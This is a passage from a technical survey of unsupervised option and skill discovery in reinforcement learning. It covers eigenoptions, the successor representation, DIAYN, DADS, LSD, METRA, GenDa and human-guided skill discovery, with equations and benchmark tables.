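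A small version of the effect appears in the two-room graph. A random agent at a2 needs 7.7 decisions on average to reach the adjacent state a1. An option for going to the door raises that to 13.5, because the agent keeps leaving the room. The two eigenoptions from the second eigenvector lower it to 5.6, because one of them brings the agent back to a1 or a2 from wherever it has wandered. The door option shortens trips between the rooms, from 38.3 decisions to 24.8 for b1 to a1, so doorway options can still help exploration, though they help least when the goal is in a corner.

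The researchers then gave the agent a reward of 1 at the opposite corner of each grid. It learned values for primitive actions by Q-learning while choosing at random between those actions and the options. Eigenoptions improved its performance in most cases, except when it had only a few of them. In tests with other start and goal positions in the four-room grid, eigenoptions almost always beat primitive actions. They also beat doorway options when the goal was far from a door, but the results were closer when the goal was near one. Options leading to random states did much worse, as they had in the tests of L-Cut.

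The best results came with 64 options in a room of only 100 cells, and an agent with an option for nearly every state has hardly simplified its problem. Steleac, Sridharan and Abel (2025), in *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery*, object that the full method produces twice as many options as there are states, and that the number of states itself becomes very large when several agents act together. The designer therefore has to decide how many options to keep. Machado and colleagues found performance fairly robust to that number, so choosing it requires less knowledge of the problem than listing subgoals does.

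### Finding the eigenvectors without the graph

An agent rarely has the complete graph, so the 2017 paper also gives a version that works from observed transitions. Each new transition from s to s′ adds a row φ(s′) − φ(s) to a matrix T, where φ(s) lists the features of state s. If each state has its own feature and T contains every transition once, then TᵀT = 2L, so a standard matrix decomposition of T recovers the eigenvectors of L without building the graph.

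Machado and colleagues applied this to Atari games, using the 1,024 bits of the console's memory as features. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one option scored 28 points without using the game's reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, some options went to the stairs, ropes and doors, much like the subgoals that Kulkarni and colleagues had chosen by hand. This is suggestive, but people helped. The researchers started the agent from six places in each game, which it reached by a fixed sequence of actions, and afterwards examined all 1,024 options because they had no guarantee that the smoothest would be the best.

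Another route is the successor representation, which Klissarov and colleagues credit with a central role in later work on options. For each pair of states, it records how often the agent can expect to visit s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less:

$$\Psi(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{S_t = s'\} \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

The agent can learn this one step at a time. After going from S to S′, it moves its estimate Ψ(S, j) slightly towards γΨ(S′, j), or towards 1 + γΨ(S′, j) if S is j.

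Eigenoptions can be computed from the successor representation Ψ because it has the same eigenvectors as I − P, a common form of the graph Laplacian. Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities, and Ψ = (I − γP)⁻¹. If Pe = μe, then (I − P)e = (1 − μ)e and Ψe = e/(1 − γμ). The smoothest eigenvectors of the Laplacian therefore have the largest eigenvalues in Ψ.

An agent that learns incrementally can also start before it has seen the whole graph. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a cycle in which the agent learns a representation from its experience, derives options from it, and uses them to collect experience that improves the representation. Suppose an agent in the two-room graph has seen only room A and the door. The second eigenvector of this four-state graph is (1, 1, 0, −2) over a1, a2, a3 and d. One of its two options ends at the door, and the agent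 can step into room B from there. Once the agent has explored room B, the same calculation gives the option that ends at b1 or b2. So even poor early data can lead to useful options, as long as the agent keeps updating them.

Jinnai and others (2019) thought an agent did not need an option for every eigenvector. Their covering options use only the second eigenvector and link the states where it is lowest and highest. These options are meant to reduce cover time, roughly how long a random agent takes to visit every state. An option acts somewhat like an extra edge in the graph. Adding an edge from a1 to b1 raises the second eigenvalue of the two-room graph from 0.27 to 0.79, so differences between the rooms fade about three times as fast. The method then repeats the calculation on the new graph to find the next option.

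### Neural estimates

In a large world, a neural network can estimate eigenvectors directly from observations. The usual training objective asks for d functions u₁, …, u_d that change as little as possible from one moment to the next:

$$\min_{u} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbb{E}\bigl[(u_i(s) - u_i(s'))^2\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[u_j(s)\,u_k(s)] = \begin{cases} 1 & j = k \\ 0 & j \neq k \end{cases}$$

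The constraint forces the functions to vary and to differ from one another. Without it, the network could output the same number everywhere.

Any rotation of the correct functions, meaning a mixture that keeps them at right angles, scores as well as the functions themselves but would give the agent different options. In a comparison in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (2021), options from an earlier method all had similarly short time scales, while options from better estimates of the functions covered both near and distant areas. The augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective (ALLO), which Klissarov and colleagues consider the state of the art, fixes the order of the functions by adjusting each one only against those that come before it.

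More seriously, most of these objectives assume that training data come evenly from the entire state space. An agent that could already collect such data would have little need for exploration options. In 2023, Klissarov and Machado addressed this with Deep Covering Eigenoptions, a deep version of the cycle that learns the eigenvectors and options while the agent acts. Whenever the agent explores, it picks an option at random and follows it for a while. They tested this in Atari games and 3D navigation, including settings where both the goal and the layout changed over time.

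### Atari from pixels

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) is the strongest test so far. Its agent, Wayfarer, receives only the screen as input. It learns six eigenfunctions (eigenvectors estimated by a network), discards the constant one, and uses both signs of the other five, which gives ten options. It also learns how much task reward to expect from each option, so it can ignore the useless ones. Each option has a 20% chance of stopping at every step, a simpler rule than the one from 2017.

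They trained it on ten games that researchers had selected because progress on them was slow. Each run lasted 200 million frames and used the same settings. The comparison agents include Rainbow and IQN, which learn without options, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and collects data from several copies at once. These are median scores from the last tenth of training:

| Game | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer | Human |
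|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 | 1,188 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −41 | −0.1 | −2.5 | 6,464 |
| Beam Rider | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 | 16,927 |
| Skiing | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 | −4,337 |

Wayfarer, which uses no hand-chosen subgoals, scored 5,108 in Montezuma's Revenge, more than twelve times h-DQN's score. But it also had about twelve times as many training steps and a much better learning algorithm, so the options explain only part of the difference. Its score is still less than 1% of what Go-Explore reached with domain knowledge.

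To measure how much the options contributed, Lintunen and Machado trained the same agent without them for 100 million frames. The full agent's median human-normalised score across games was 2.51 times that of the agent without options, but its mean was only 1.21 times as high. Another variant followed Klissarov and Machado in using options only for exploration. It did well in the games that are hardest to explore but worse overall, which suggests that the options also help the agent work out which behaviour earned a reward.

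The individual options are perhaps better evidence than the scores. In Private Eye, a detective game, one option led the agent to a gun that matters for solving the case after just 6% of training. Reaching the gun with primitive actions takes about 600 correct decisions in a row. In Montezuma's Revenge, options the agent had learned in the first room let it climb ropes and avoid skulls in rooms it had never entered. In one run, the agent preferred options soon after it discovered a room, then shifted to primitive actions as the room became familiar.

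Wayfarer nearly passes the practical test of working unchanged in new environments, though its shared settings came from a search and it did poorly in Beam Rider and Skiing. It also relies on the assumption that the agent should attend to what it controls, which is designer knowledge too but isn't specific to any one game. Without this assumption, the smoothest eigenfunction in Freeway tracked the two slowest cars, which the agent cannot influence. Lintunen and Machado therefore trained the network to predict the agent's actions as well, after which the eigenfunction tracked the chicken's height on the screen.

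Steleac and colleagues chose a more specific state description for teams of agents. They described each joint state by how far apart the agents were on each feature, then applied the Laplacian to that description. Because people had built coordination into the state features, the resulting options brought agents into alignment and improved coordination in two simulated domains, one of them based on the cooking game Overcooked.

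### Novelty, penalties and continuous control

The ordinary Laplacian describes the shape of the known graph, but not how often the agent has visited each part. Theophilou and Simsek (2025) added visit counts to it in *Novel Exploration via Orthogonality*. The new eigenvectors have their extreme values at the least visited states, so the options lead there. They proved that eigenvectors with eigenvalues below certain thresholds always point towards novel states, even in graphs where some moves cannot be reversed. Their method explored better than eigenoptions and covering options in many environments, all with few enough states for exact counts. In 2026, Vijayan and others extended the approach to pixels by estimating the counts.

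The ordinary Laplacian also ignores rewards, so it doesn't favour the low-penalty gaps that betweenness found in the penalised grid. In 2025, Tse and others replaced the successor representation with the default representation, which also accounts for rewards along the way. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the resulting options explore differently around regions of negative reward. In 2026, Tse and Machado proposed a way to estimate the default representation's main eigenvector with a neural network. These options now depend on the task, but they could help an agent avoid many heavily penalised mistakes.

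For continuous control, Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, use eigenvectors as building blocks for rewards. The method has three stages:

1. Learn the k smoothest eigenvectors from a dataset without rewards.
2. Train one policy that takes a list of k weights as input and maximises the corresponding weighted sum of eigenvectors.
3. When a task arrives, train a second policy that chooses new weights every few steps.

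They also proved a bound on what the agent loses by replacing the true reward r with the best weighted sum of eigenvectors:

$$\|v^* - v_k^*\|_\infty \le \frac{\|r\|_G}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\lambda_k}}$$

The left side is the largest error in the optimal values of states. On the right, λ_k is the highest eigenvalue used, and ‖r‖_G measures how sharply the reward changes between neighbouring states. The bound is tight for smooth rewards and loosens as these changes get sharper.

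A sparse reward changes about as abruptly as a reward can. In the two-room graph, each of the three smoothest eigenvectors has the same value at b1 and b2, so no weighted sum of them can reward one state without the other. The two states first differ in an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The eigenvectors with low eigenvalues are good for getting an agent into the right region, but keeping only those assumes that finer distinctions don't matter.

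Switching between weights, the third stage of the method, reduces this problem. Chandrasekar and Machado tested it on twelve tasks with three simulated bodies: a cheetah, a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker. They compared it with TD3, a standard algorithm that learns each task from scratch, over the first 200,000 steps. With ten eigenvectors, their agent accumulated on average 1.3 times as much reward as TD3 on the cheetah tasks, 2.9 times on the four-legged tasks and 2.1 times on the walker tasks. When the cheetah's task was to run backwards, however, the agent accumulated only 0.7 times as much as TD3.

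For the four-legged robot, a single eigenvector was enough for the best performance without further training. It captured torso height, which matters for all four of the robot's tasks, even though the method used no prior information about height's importance. The comparison with TD3 does not count pre-training or the collection of the dataset by a separate exploration algorithm. The choice of that algorithm also limits what variation the eigenvectors can describe.

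## Skills learned by being distinguishable: DIAYN and its successors

Bottleneck methods and eigenoptions derive behaviour from how states connect. A third family learns behaviour directly. The agent learns a set of skills at once, each with its own label z, and earns a reward when a second network correctly predicts from the visited states which skill is running. This requires no task reward, list of subgoals or graph.

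*Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, DIAYN, and gave several reasons for learning skills this way. Skills learned beforehand can shorten the search for a sparse reward. Letting an agent act often takes few resources, whereas judging its behaviour can take a person's time. Writing a reward function that produces the intended behaviour is hard, and in an unfamiliar environment the designer may not even know which tasks the agent should be able to do. Skills learned with no task in mind could serve many tasks, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

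### Mutual information and VIC

These methods need a measure of how well a state identifies a skill. They start from entropy, which measures uncertainty about a variable:

$$H[Z] = -\sum_z p(z) \ln p(z)$$

Two equally likely skills have an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and fifty have ln 50 ≈ 3.9. The conditional entropy H[Z|S] is the uncertainty about the skill that remains, on average, after an observer has seen a state. Mutual information is the reduction:

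$$I(S;Z) = H[Z] - H[Z \mid S] = H[S] - H[S \mid Z]$$

The mutual information is 0 if all skills visit the same states equally often, because seeing a state then doesn't help identify the skill, and it equals H[Z] if no two skills visit the same state. The same quantity can be written as H[S] − H[S | Z], which is high when the skills together visit many states but the states each skill visits are predictable.

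*Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) applied mutual information to options and the states in which they end. If an agent has three options, but two of them always end in the same state, it effectively has only two. Maximising mutual information therefore means maximising the number of outcomes that the agent can reliably bring about, a quantity known as empowerment.

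They justified this by arguing that what an agent can achieve does not depend on its current goal. Earlier researchers had looked for a few options suited to a particular task, partly because a small set is easier to plan with. Gregor and colleagues replied that even the full set of options is much smaller than the set of action sequences, since many sequences end in the same state. If similar options also have similar representations, a planner only needs to find the right region of the representation space.

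In one test, an agent learned 30 options in a small grid where a random push followed one step in five. After training, the options ended in different, compact areas that together spread over the grid. Another grid had squares where a wrong move sent the agent into a trap, and moves sometimes failed. An agent following a fixed sequence of actions there soon loses track of where it is and falls into a trap, so the area scored very low on older measures of empowerment. VIC's options respond to the current state, and the agent learned to move around the area safely.

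### The DIAYN objective

DIAYN extends this idea to simulated robots. It looks at every state along the way instead of only the last one, and its objective combines three quantities. I(S;Z) should be high, so that the skill determines which states the agent visits. I(A;Z|S) should be low, so that states and not actions identify the skill. (An observer cannot tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup does not move.) Finally, H[A|S] should be high, because skills that act randomly and still remain recognisable have to keep well apart. Written out, the objective simplifies:

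$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{F} &= I(S;Z) + H[A \mid S] - I(A;Z \mid S) \\
&= \bigl(H[Z] - H[Z \mid S]\bigr) + H[A \mid S] - \bigl(H[A \mid S] - H[A \mid S,Z]\bigr) \\
&= H[Z] - H[Z \mid S] + H[A \mid S,Z]
\end{aligned}$$

Eysenbach and colleagues fix H[Z] at its maximum by making every skill equally likely. They maximize H[A|S,Z] with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that already gives the agent a bonus for random actions. The remaining term, −H[Z|S], is the average of log p(z|s), the log probability of the correct skill given the state.

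Computing p(z|s) exactly would require going through all states and skills, so they train a discriminator, a network q(z|s) that guesses the skill from the state. On average, log q(z|s) can never exceed log p(z|s), and the two are equal only when the discriminator is perfect. Replacing one with the other gives a lower bound on the objective:

$$\mathcal{F} \;\ge\; H[A \mid S,Z] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\bigr]$$

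A poor discriminator can therefore make the skills look worse than they are, but not better. The expression inside the expectation becomes the agent's intrinsic reward:

$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Without the constant log p(z) term, no reward could be above zero, and an agent able to end the episode early, for instance by falling over, would learn to end it as soon as possible.

Training repeats these steps:

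1. At the start of an episode, draw a skill z at random.
2. Follow that skill's policy, π(a|s,z), until the episode ends.
3. Compute the reward in each visited state from the discriminator's current guess.
4. Update the policy to earn more of this reward, plus 0.1 times the entropy of its actions.
5. Train the discriminator to recognise z from the visited states.

Both updates push the same objective upwards. This makes training more stable than in methods that set two networks against each other.

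### Two skills in two rooms

Suppose an agent in the two-room graph learns two skills, each sampled with probability 1/2. In a state that only one skill visits, the discriminator learns to assign that skill probability 1, so the reward is ln 1 − ln ½ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If both skills visit the door d equally often, the discriminator learns to assign each skill probability 1/2 there, and the reward is ln ½ − ln ½ = 0 for both.

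Unequal sharing makes the skills diverge. If skill 1 makes three quarters of the visits to a3, it receives a reward of ln(0.75/0.5) ≈ 0.41 on each visit, while skill 2 receives ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ −0.69. Skill 2 will learn to avoid a3, which makes a3 an even better sign of skill 1.

The discriminator's reward alone does not push them *far* apart, though. This table compares three pairs of skills by their long-run rewards per step, leaving out the time it takes to reach each area:

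| Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Discriminator reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wanders everywhere | wanders everywhere | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| sits at a1 | sits at a2 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| wanders in room A | wanders in room B | 0.693 | 0.110 | 0.803 |

Without the entropy bonus, two skills that stay in neighbouring states earn the same reward as two that occupy different rooms. With it, the skills in different rooms earn about 16% more in this example, because each can choose among three moves without being mistaken for the other.

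Eysenbach and colleagues proved a similar result for square grids. Splitting the grid in half between two skills is one optimal solution without the bonus, and approaches the optimum with the bonus as the grid grows. The bonus also favours short borders, such as doorways, because a skill at the edge of its region has to avoid actions that would take it outside.

### What the skills could do

The main tests used three simulated bodies: a half-cheetah (a flat, two-legged runner), a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. Without any task reward, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. The hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve.

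The standard benchmark task for each body is to move forwards quickly. Many of the half-cheetah and hopper skills scored well on it, although picking them out requires the task's reward. Some hopper skills kept the body standing or hopping for the entire episode and scored at least 1,000, while ordinary algorithms trained on the task reach between 1,000 and 3,000.

The ant did less well. None of its skills walked in a straight line or beat the roughly 1,000 points an ant gets for surviving while doing nothing. An ant can move in any direction on a plane, so its skills can be distinguishable in many ways besides walking straight.

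A skill can also be a starting point for further training. On all three bodies, an agent that started from its best DIAYN skill learned the benchmark task faster than one trained from scratch. The comparison leaves out the training needed to learn the skills, which is fair only if acting in the environment takes few resources or many tasks reuse the same skills.

The hierarchical tests bear more directly on sparse rewards. A second policy, the meta-controller, learned to pick a skill and run it for a fixed time before picking again:

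- In the hurdles task, the half-cheetah had to bound over boxes 25 cm high, placed every three metres. The meta-controller chose a new skill every 10 steps.
- In the navigation task, the ant had to visit five waypoints in order at the corners of a square with four-metre sides. It received 1 point at each and nothing in between. The meta-controller chose a new skill every 100 steps.

DIAYN beat all three comparison methods on both tasks. Two were standard algorithms without a hierarchy, and the third, VIME, adds a bonus for exploration. DIAYN succeeded on the ant task even though the reward was sparse and nobody had specified that walking would be useful. A variant whose discriminator received only the ant's centre of mass did better still, an early case of what is now called the x-y prior.

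Keeping the distribution over skills, p(z), fixed turned out to be important. VIC can also learn p(z), choosing a skill more often if it is easier to recognise. Those skills then get more practice and become even easier to recognise, while the rest stop improving. Eysenbach and colleagues measured this effect with the effective number of skills, $e^{H[Z]}$, which is 2 for two skills used equally often but only 1.4 if they are used 90% and 10% of the time. When DIAYN learned p(z) as VIC does, the effective number fell by about a factor of ten.

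### A guarantee for unknown tasks

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) made the strongest theoretical argument for these methods in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They asked how an agent should prepare if an adversary will choose its reward function.

Let ρ be the distribution over states that the agent starts with. After seeing the reward r, the agent adapts to a new distribution ρ*. It pays a cost for the reward it still misses and another for how far ρ* is from ρ, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures. They proved that

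$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{r}\,\min_{\rho^*}\Bigl[\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]}_{\text{missed reward}} + D_{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho)\Bigr] = \max_{p(z)} I(S;Z)$$

where ρ⁺ is the best distribution the agent could have had for r. The agent achieves this minimum by starting from the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information.

For example, in the two-room graph, if the number of skills is unlimited and travel time is ignored, the agent maximises mutual information with seven skills, each staying in a different state. The maximum is ln 7 ≈ 1.95. If the agent picks a skill at random, it is equally likely to be in any state. Suppose the adversary puts an enormous reward on b1. Moving all the probability to b1 incurs a penalty of ln 7, as would moving it to any other state. A starting distribution that favoured room A would increase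 the penalty for moving to room B, and the adversary would put the reward there.

This is a good reason to learn distinguishable skills when nothing is known about the task, but it depends on an idealised form of adaptation in which the agent makes a single exact adjustment and does not have to collect data. The same paper also proves that, although each skill is optimal for some reward function, the skills generally do not include an optimal policy for every reward function, however many the agent learns. Beyond a certain number, new skills duplicate old ones.

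Real tasks are also rarely chosen by an adversary. The guarantee gives equal weight to the difference between a1 and a2 and the difference between a1 and b1, but most people who train a walking robot don't consider the two equally important.

### DADS: skills with predictable effects

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (DADS), wanted skills that an agent could plan with. For that, the agent has to know what each skill will do. Their objective is the mutual information between a skill and the *next* state, given the current one:

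$$I(s'; z \mid s) = H(s' \mid s) - H(s' \mid s, z)$$

DADS replaces the discriminator with a model q(s′|s,z) that predicts where skill z will take the agent next. The reward compares this prediction with the average prediction for other randomly drawn skills. It is high when different skills lead to different next states but each skill's effect is easy to predict.

When two skills pass through the door of the two-room graph equally often, DIAYN gives both a reward of 0 there. DADS gives each a reward of ln 2 if one always leaves for a3 and the other for b3, because the skill then determines the next state. If both choose their exits at random, DADS also gives them 0.

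The prediction model can be reused to plan for a new task. A planner samples many sequences of skills, simulates each with the model, and scores them using the task's reward. It runs the first skill of the most promising plan for several steps, then plans again. A simulated humanoid followed a series of goals this way without further training. Sharma and colleagues also found that planning over skills worked much better than standard planning over single actions, including in tasks with sparse rewards. Planning with the model requires less training than DIAYN's meta-controller, which has to learn each new task by trial and error.

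### LSD: rewarding distance

DADS still has the weakness shown by the earlier example of two skills that stayed at a1 and a2. Mutual information stays the same if every difference between states shrinks by a factor of a thousand, as long as the differences remain detectable. For a robot, bending a knee slightly may be enough to identify a skill, and this is much easier to learn than walking.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed that this happens in practice in *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (LSD). When they trained DIAYN and DADS on the ant with continuous skills and no x-y prior, the ant learned to hold various poses and hardly went anywhere.

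Their repair starts from VIC's objective. Let a skill z be a short list of numbers, and let φ be a network that maps each state to a point in a space of the same size, the latent space. Write Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) for the agent's movement in that space over an episode. If the discriminator is a normal distribution centred on Δ, then up to a constant its average log probability is the average of

$$\Delta^\top z \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

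The product Δᵀz is large when the agent moves far in the direction z. The squared length counts *against* long movements, which helps explain why the skills stay close to home. LSD drops the squared length. Without it, φ could simply output enormous numbers, so LSD also adds a constraint:

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert \le \lVert x - y \rVert \quad \text{for all states } x, y$$

The agent can now score highly only by making a large change in its actual state. The reward for each step is (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, and these rewards add up to Δᵀz over the episode.

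With this change, the ant learned to travel far in almost every direction. Both the ant and a humanoid covered more of the floor with LSD than with any comparison method, even when the other methods had the x-y prior or similar help. Skills with separate labels were more varied. Of the ant's 16 such skills, five moved it around, six rotated it, three were poses and two were flips.

LSD's representation also lets the agent pursue a goal g without further training, by picking the skill that points from φ(s) to φ(g). In one task with several goals in a row, this method did better than a trained meta-controller.

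LSD also moved objects in a wide range of directions in three tests with a robot arm, but Park and colleagues had restricted skill discovery in those tests to the object's state. A person had therefore already decided that the object was what mattered.

### METRA: counting steps instead

LSD measures distance between raw states, which makes little sense for camera images because two pictures with nearly identical pixels can show places far apart. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Temporal distance depends only on how the environment works, so it is the same whether the agent sees coordinates or pixels.

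The underlying objective is a relative of mutual information. Mutual information compares how often skills and states occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated, using a measure that ignores distance. METRA makes the same comparison with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. After some simplification, the objective becomes:

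$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\bigr)^\top z\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s') \rVert \le 1$$

for all states s and s′ that are one step apart. It follows that no two states can be further apart in the latent space than the number of steps between them.

On the two-room graph, one function that meets the constraint is −2 at a1 and a2, −1 at a3, 0 at d, 1 at b3, and 2 at b1 and b2. A skill with z = 1 that goes from a1 to b1 earns 1 for each step, or 4 in total. No permitted function gives more than 1 for going from a1 to a2. DIAYN's discriminator rewards these two outcomes equally, but under the constraint their maximum rewards differ by a factor of four.

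These values also look a lot like the graph's second eigenvector, and METRA's step reward has the same form as an eigenoption's reward. Park and colleagues suspected a deep connection between the two families but did not find a formal one.

Training alternates between collecting episodes with random skills, updating φ, and updating the policy with soft actor-critic. Park and colleagues tested the method in five environments against 11 earlier methods, usually with eight runs each. The results favour it strongly:

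- METRA was the first method to learn varied ways of moving from 64 × 64 camera images alone, for both a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The earlier skill discovery methods got almost nowhere in those two environments.
- With a meta-controller choosing among the skills, METRA was best or close to best on all five downstream tasks (tasks with a reward that arrive after the skills have been learned).
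- When the task was to reach a given goal, it did best in all five environments without any further training. One of its rivals there was LEXA, then a leading method for that purpose.

Methods that only try to see as many new states as possible did badly even with the ant, whose state here has just 29 numbers, because an agent can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without leaving its starting place. METRA's latent space leaves out most of these combinations. When limited to two dimensions, it represented the x and y position of both the ant and the humanoid, even though position had not been specified as important.

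This is probably the best evidence that an objective can replace a designer's hint, though the researchers helped a little by colouring the floor so that an image showed the robot's location.

### Where the methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argued in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA's success does not count against mutual information itself, though it had seemed to. They pointed out that METRA's training procedure enforces its constraint only on average. An individual step may be longer than 1, so the limit of 4 between a1 and b1 is approximate in practice. With this looser constraint, φ's training objective is close to a standard lower bound on mutual information. The policy's objective is another such bound plus a term that encourages exploration.

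Zheng and colleagues then built a simpler method from these pieces, contrastive successor features (CSF), which performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. Their analysis suggests that earlier methods failed largely because the reward included a term that discouraged exploration, similar to the squared length that LSD had removed.

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) kept even closer to the original idea. Its method, SD3, estimates how often each skill visits each state and rewards a skill for being where the others are not. In its simplest setting, this objective is exactly mutual information. Each skill could still end up staying in a single state, so SD3 adds a bonus for states that the current skill has rarely visited. The skills spread out until they overlap, then separate, and the cycle repeats. SD3 achieved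 the best results on various downstream tasks in a standard benchmark for reward-free learning. In a maze test, DIAYN and DADS produced clearly different paths but never reached the right-hand side of the maze in 250,000 steps.

The newest method is GenDa, from *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026; not the Park of METRA). It builds on METRA and fixes two problems.

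One problem is that skill labels go out of date. METRA stores old episodes with the skill that produced them, but the meaning of each skill changes as φ changes, so an episode saved as "skill z" may later look like a different skill. GenDa relabels each stored episode with the direction the agent travelled according to the current φ. An extra training term keeps these directions varied, since otherwise φ could make them all the same.

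The other problem is that skills stop working in unfamiliar places. METRA's policy takes the robot's absolute position as input, and the robot always starts from the same spot during training. If the starting point changes, the same skill may send the robot somewhere else. GenDa instead gives the policy the output of an encoder trained to keep only the information φ lacks. Because φ mostly captures position, the policy is left with information about the body.

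The effect on success rates is large. In each task below, the agent had to reach a goal by choosing among skills it had already learned:

| Task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Quadruped, usual start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
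| Dog, usual start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Humanoid from pixels, usual start | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

METRA's 0.04 with a random start suggests that its skills were less reusable than its earlier results implied. The dog is a demanding test, with 226 numbers describing its state and 38 to control, and GenDa was the only one of the three methods to learn useful skills for it. GenDa also needs less experience. After a fifth of the usual pre-training steps, it succeeded 73% of the time with the humanoid's usual start and 77% with a random one. These results are averages over four runs. Some vary a lot between runs, but the gaps between methods in the random-start tasks are too wide for that to matter much.

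GenDa remains weak at precise manipulation. Park and colleagues attribute this to the objective it inherits from METRA, which rewards large movements, while handling an object often takes small ones. Like METRA, GenDa was tested on simulated bodies and robot arms rather than video games. Lintunen and Machado's eigenoptions have the best results on the hardest Atari games for an agent learning from a single stream of experience.

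## The case for adding human guidance openly

METRA rewards a skill for the distance it covers, regardless of how the body moves. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simulated cheetah trained with METRA from camera images flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. Flipping covers distance, but it could break a real robot.

Researchers who favour guidance argue that a preference for running over rolling is a fact about people, so an agent cannot find it in the environment and someone has to supply it. These researchers would rather make the preference an explicit input than hide it in the state features or apply it later by discarding skills. They also argue that unguided discovery works less well the more joints a body has.

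### Diverse skills that nobody can use

*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (RGSD; Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument about joints with a simulated humanoid. The humanoid has 23 joints with three axes each, so its policy controls 69 numbers. If each number could only be high or low, the humanoid would have 2⁶⁹ postures, or about 6 × 10²⁰, while a half-cheetah with six joints would have 64. Very few of the humanoid's postures are part of anything like walking or punching, and a reward for variety does not favour those few. After training with METRA, the humanoid's arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and at random.

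This comparison disadvantages METRA more than it appears to. The humanoid's state describes its posture and movement but not its absolute position. METRA's rewards add up to the overall change in state, and a walking humanoid returns to the same posture with every stride, so the rewards for a complete stride add up to zero. Rho and colleagues explain this and argue that adding absolute position would make METRA learn only to move in different directions. That would still be useful for many tasks. GenDa, which uses position, worked even on the many-jointed dog. The case that unguided discovery cannot scale is therefore weaker than the case that it ignores how a body moves.

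Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) estimate the waste in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*. They picked four kinds of behaviour that mattered for each simulated body, then labelled random segments of what the agent did while it learned. Only 15% of the segments from a four-legged robot and 2% of those from a hopper showed any of the four.

### Choosing what should vary

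The most direct remedy is to let the user decide which parts of the state the skills should vary. Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, did this for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. The user makes four decisions:

1. Split the state into factors, such as position and turning speed, and give each factor its own part of the skill label.
2. Choose DIAYN or METRA for each factor. METRA suits position, which can keep changing without limit, and DIAYN suits quantities that stay within a range.
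3. List the body's symmetries. The algorithm adds mirrored copies of everything the robot does to the training data, so practice at turning left also trains turning right.
4. Write a "style" reward for a safe, neutral behaviour such as standing still, and penalties for things like high joint torques.

The agent's reward is then

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\, r_i(s_i, z_i) + \lambda_{N+1}\, r_{\text{style}} + r_{\text{penalties}}$$

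where $r_i$ is the DIAYN or METRA reward for factor i. The weights λ change at random during training and the policy receives them as input, so an operator can later choose which factor matters most.

In the main test, a second policy used the learned skills to reach points up to 15 metres away on rough ground:

| Skills available | Goal reached |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| DIAYN on the whole state | 3.4% |
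| DIAYN for both position and turning | 3.9% |
| METRA for both position and turning | 9.0% |
| METRA on the whole state | 30.0% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 79.7% |
| A hand-tuned walking controller | 87.1% |

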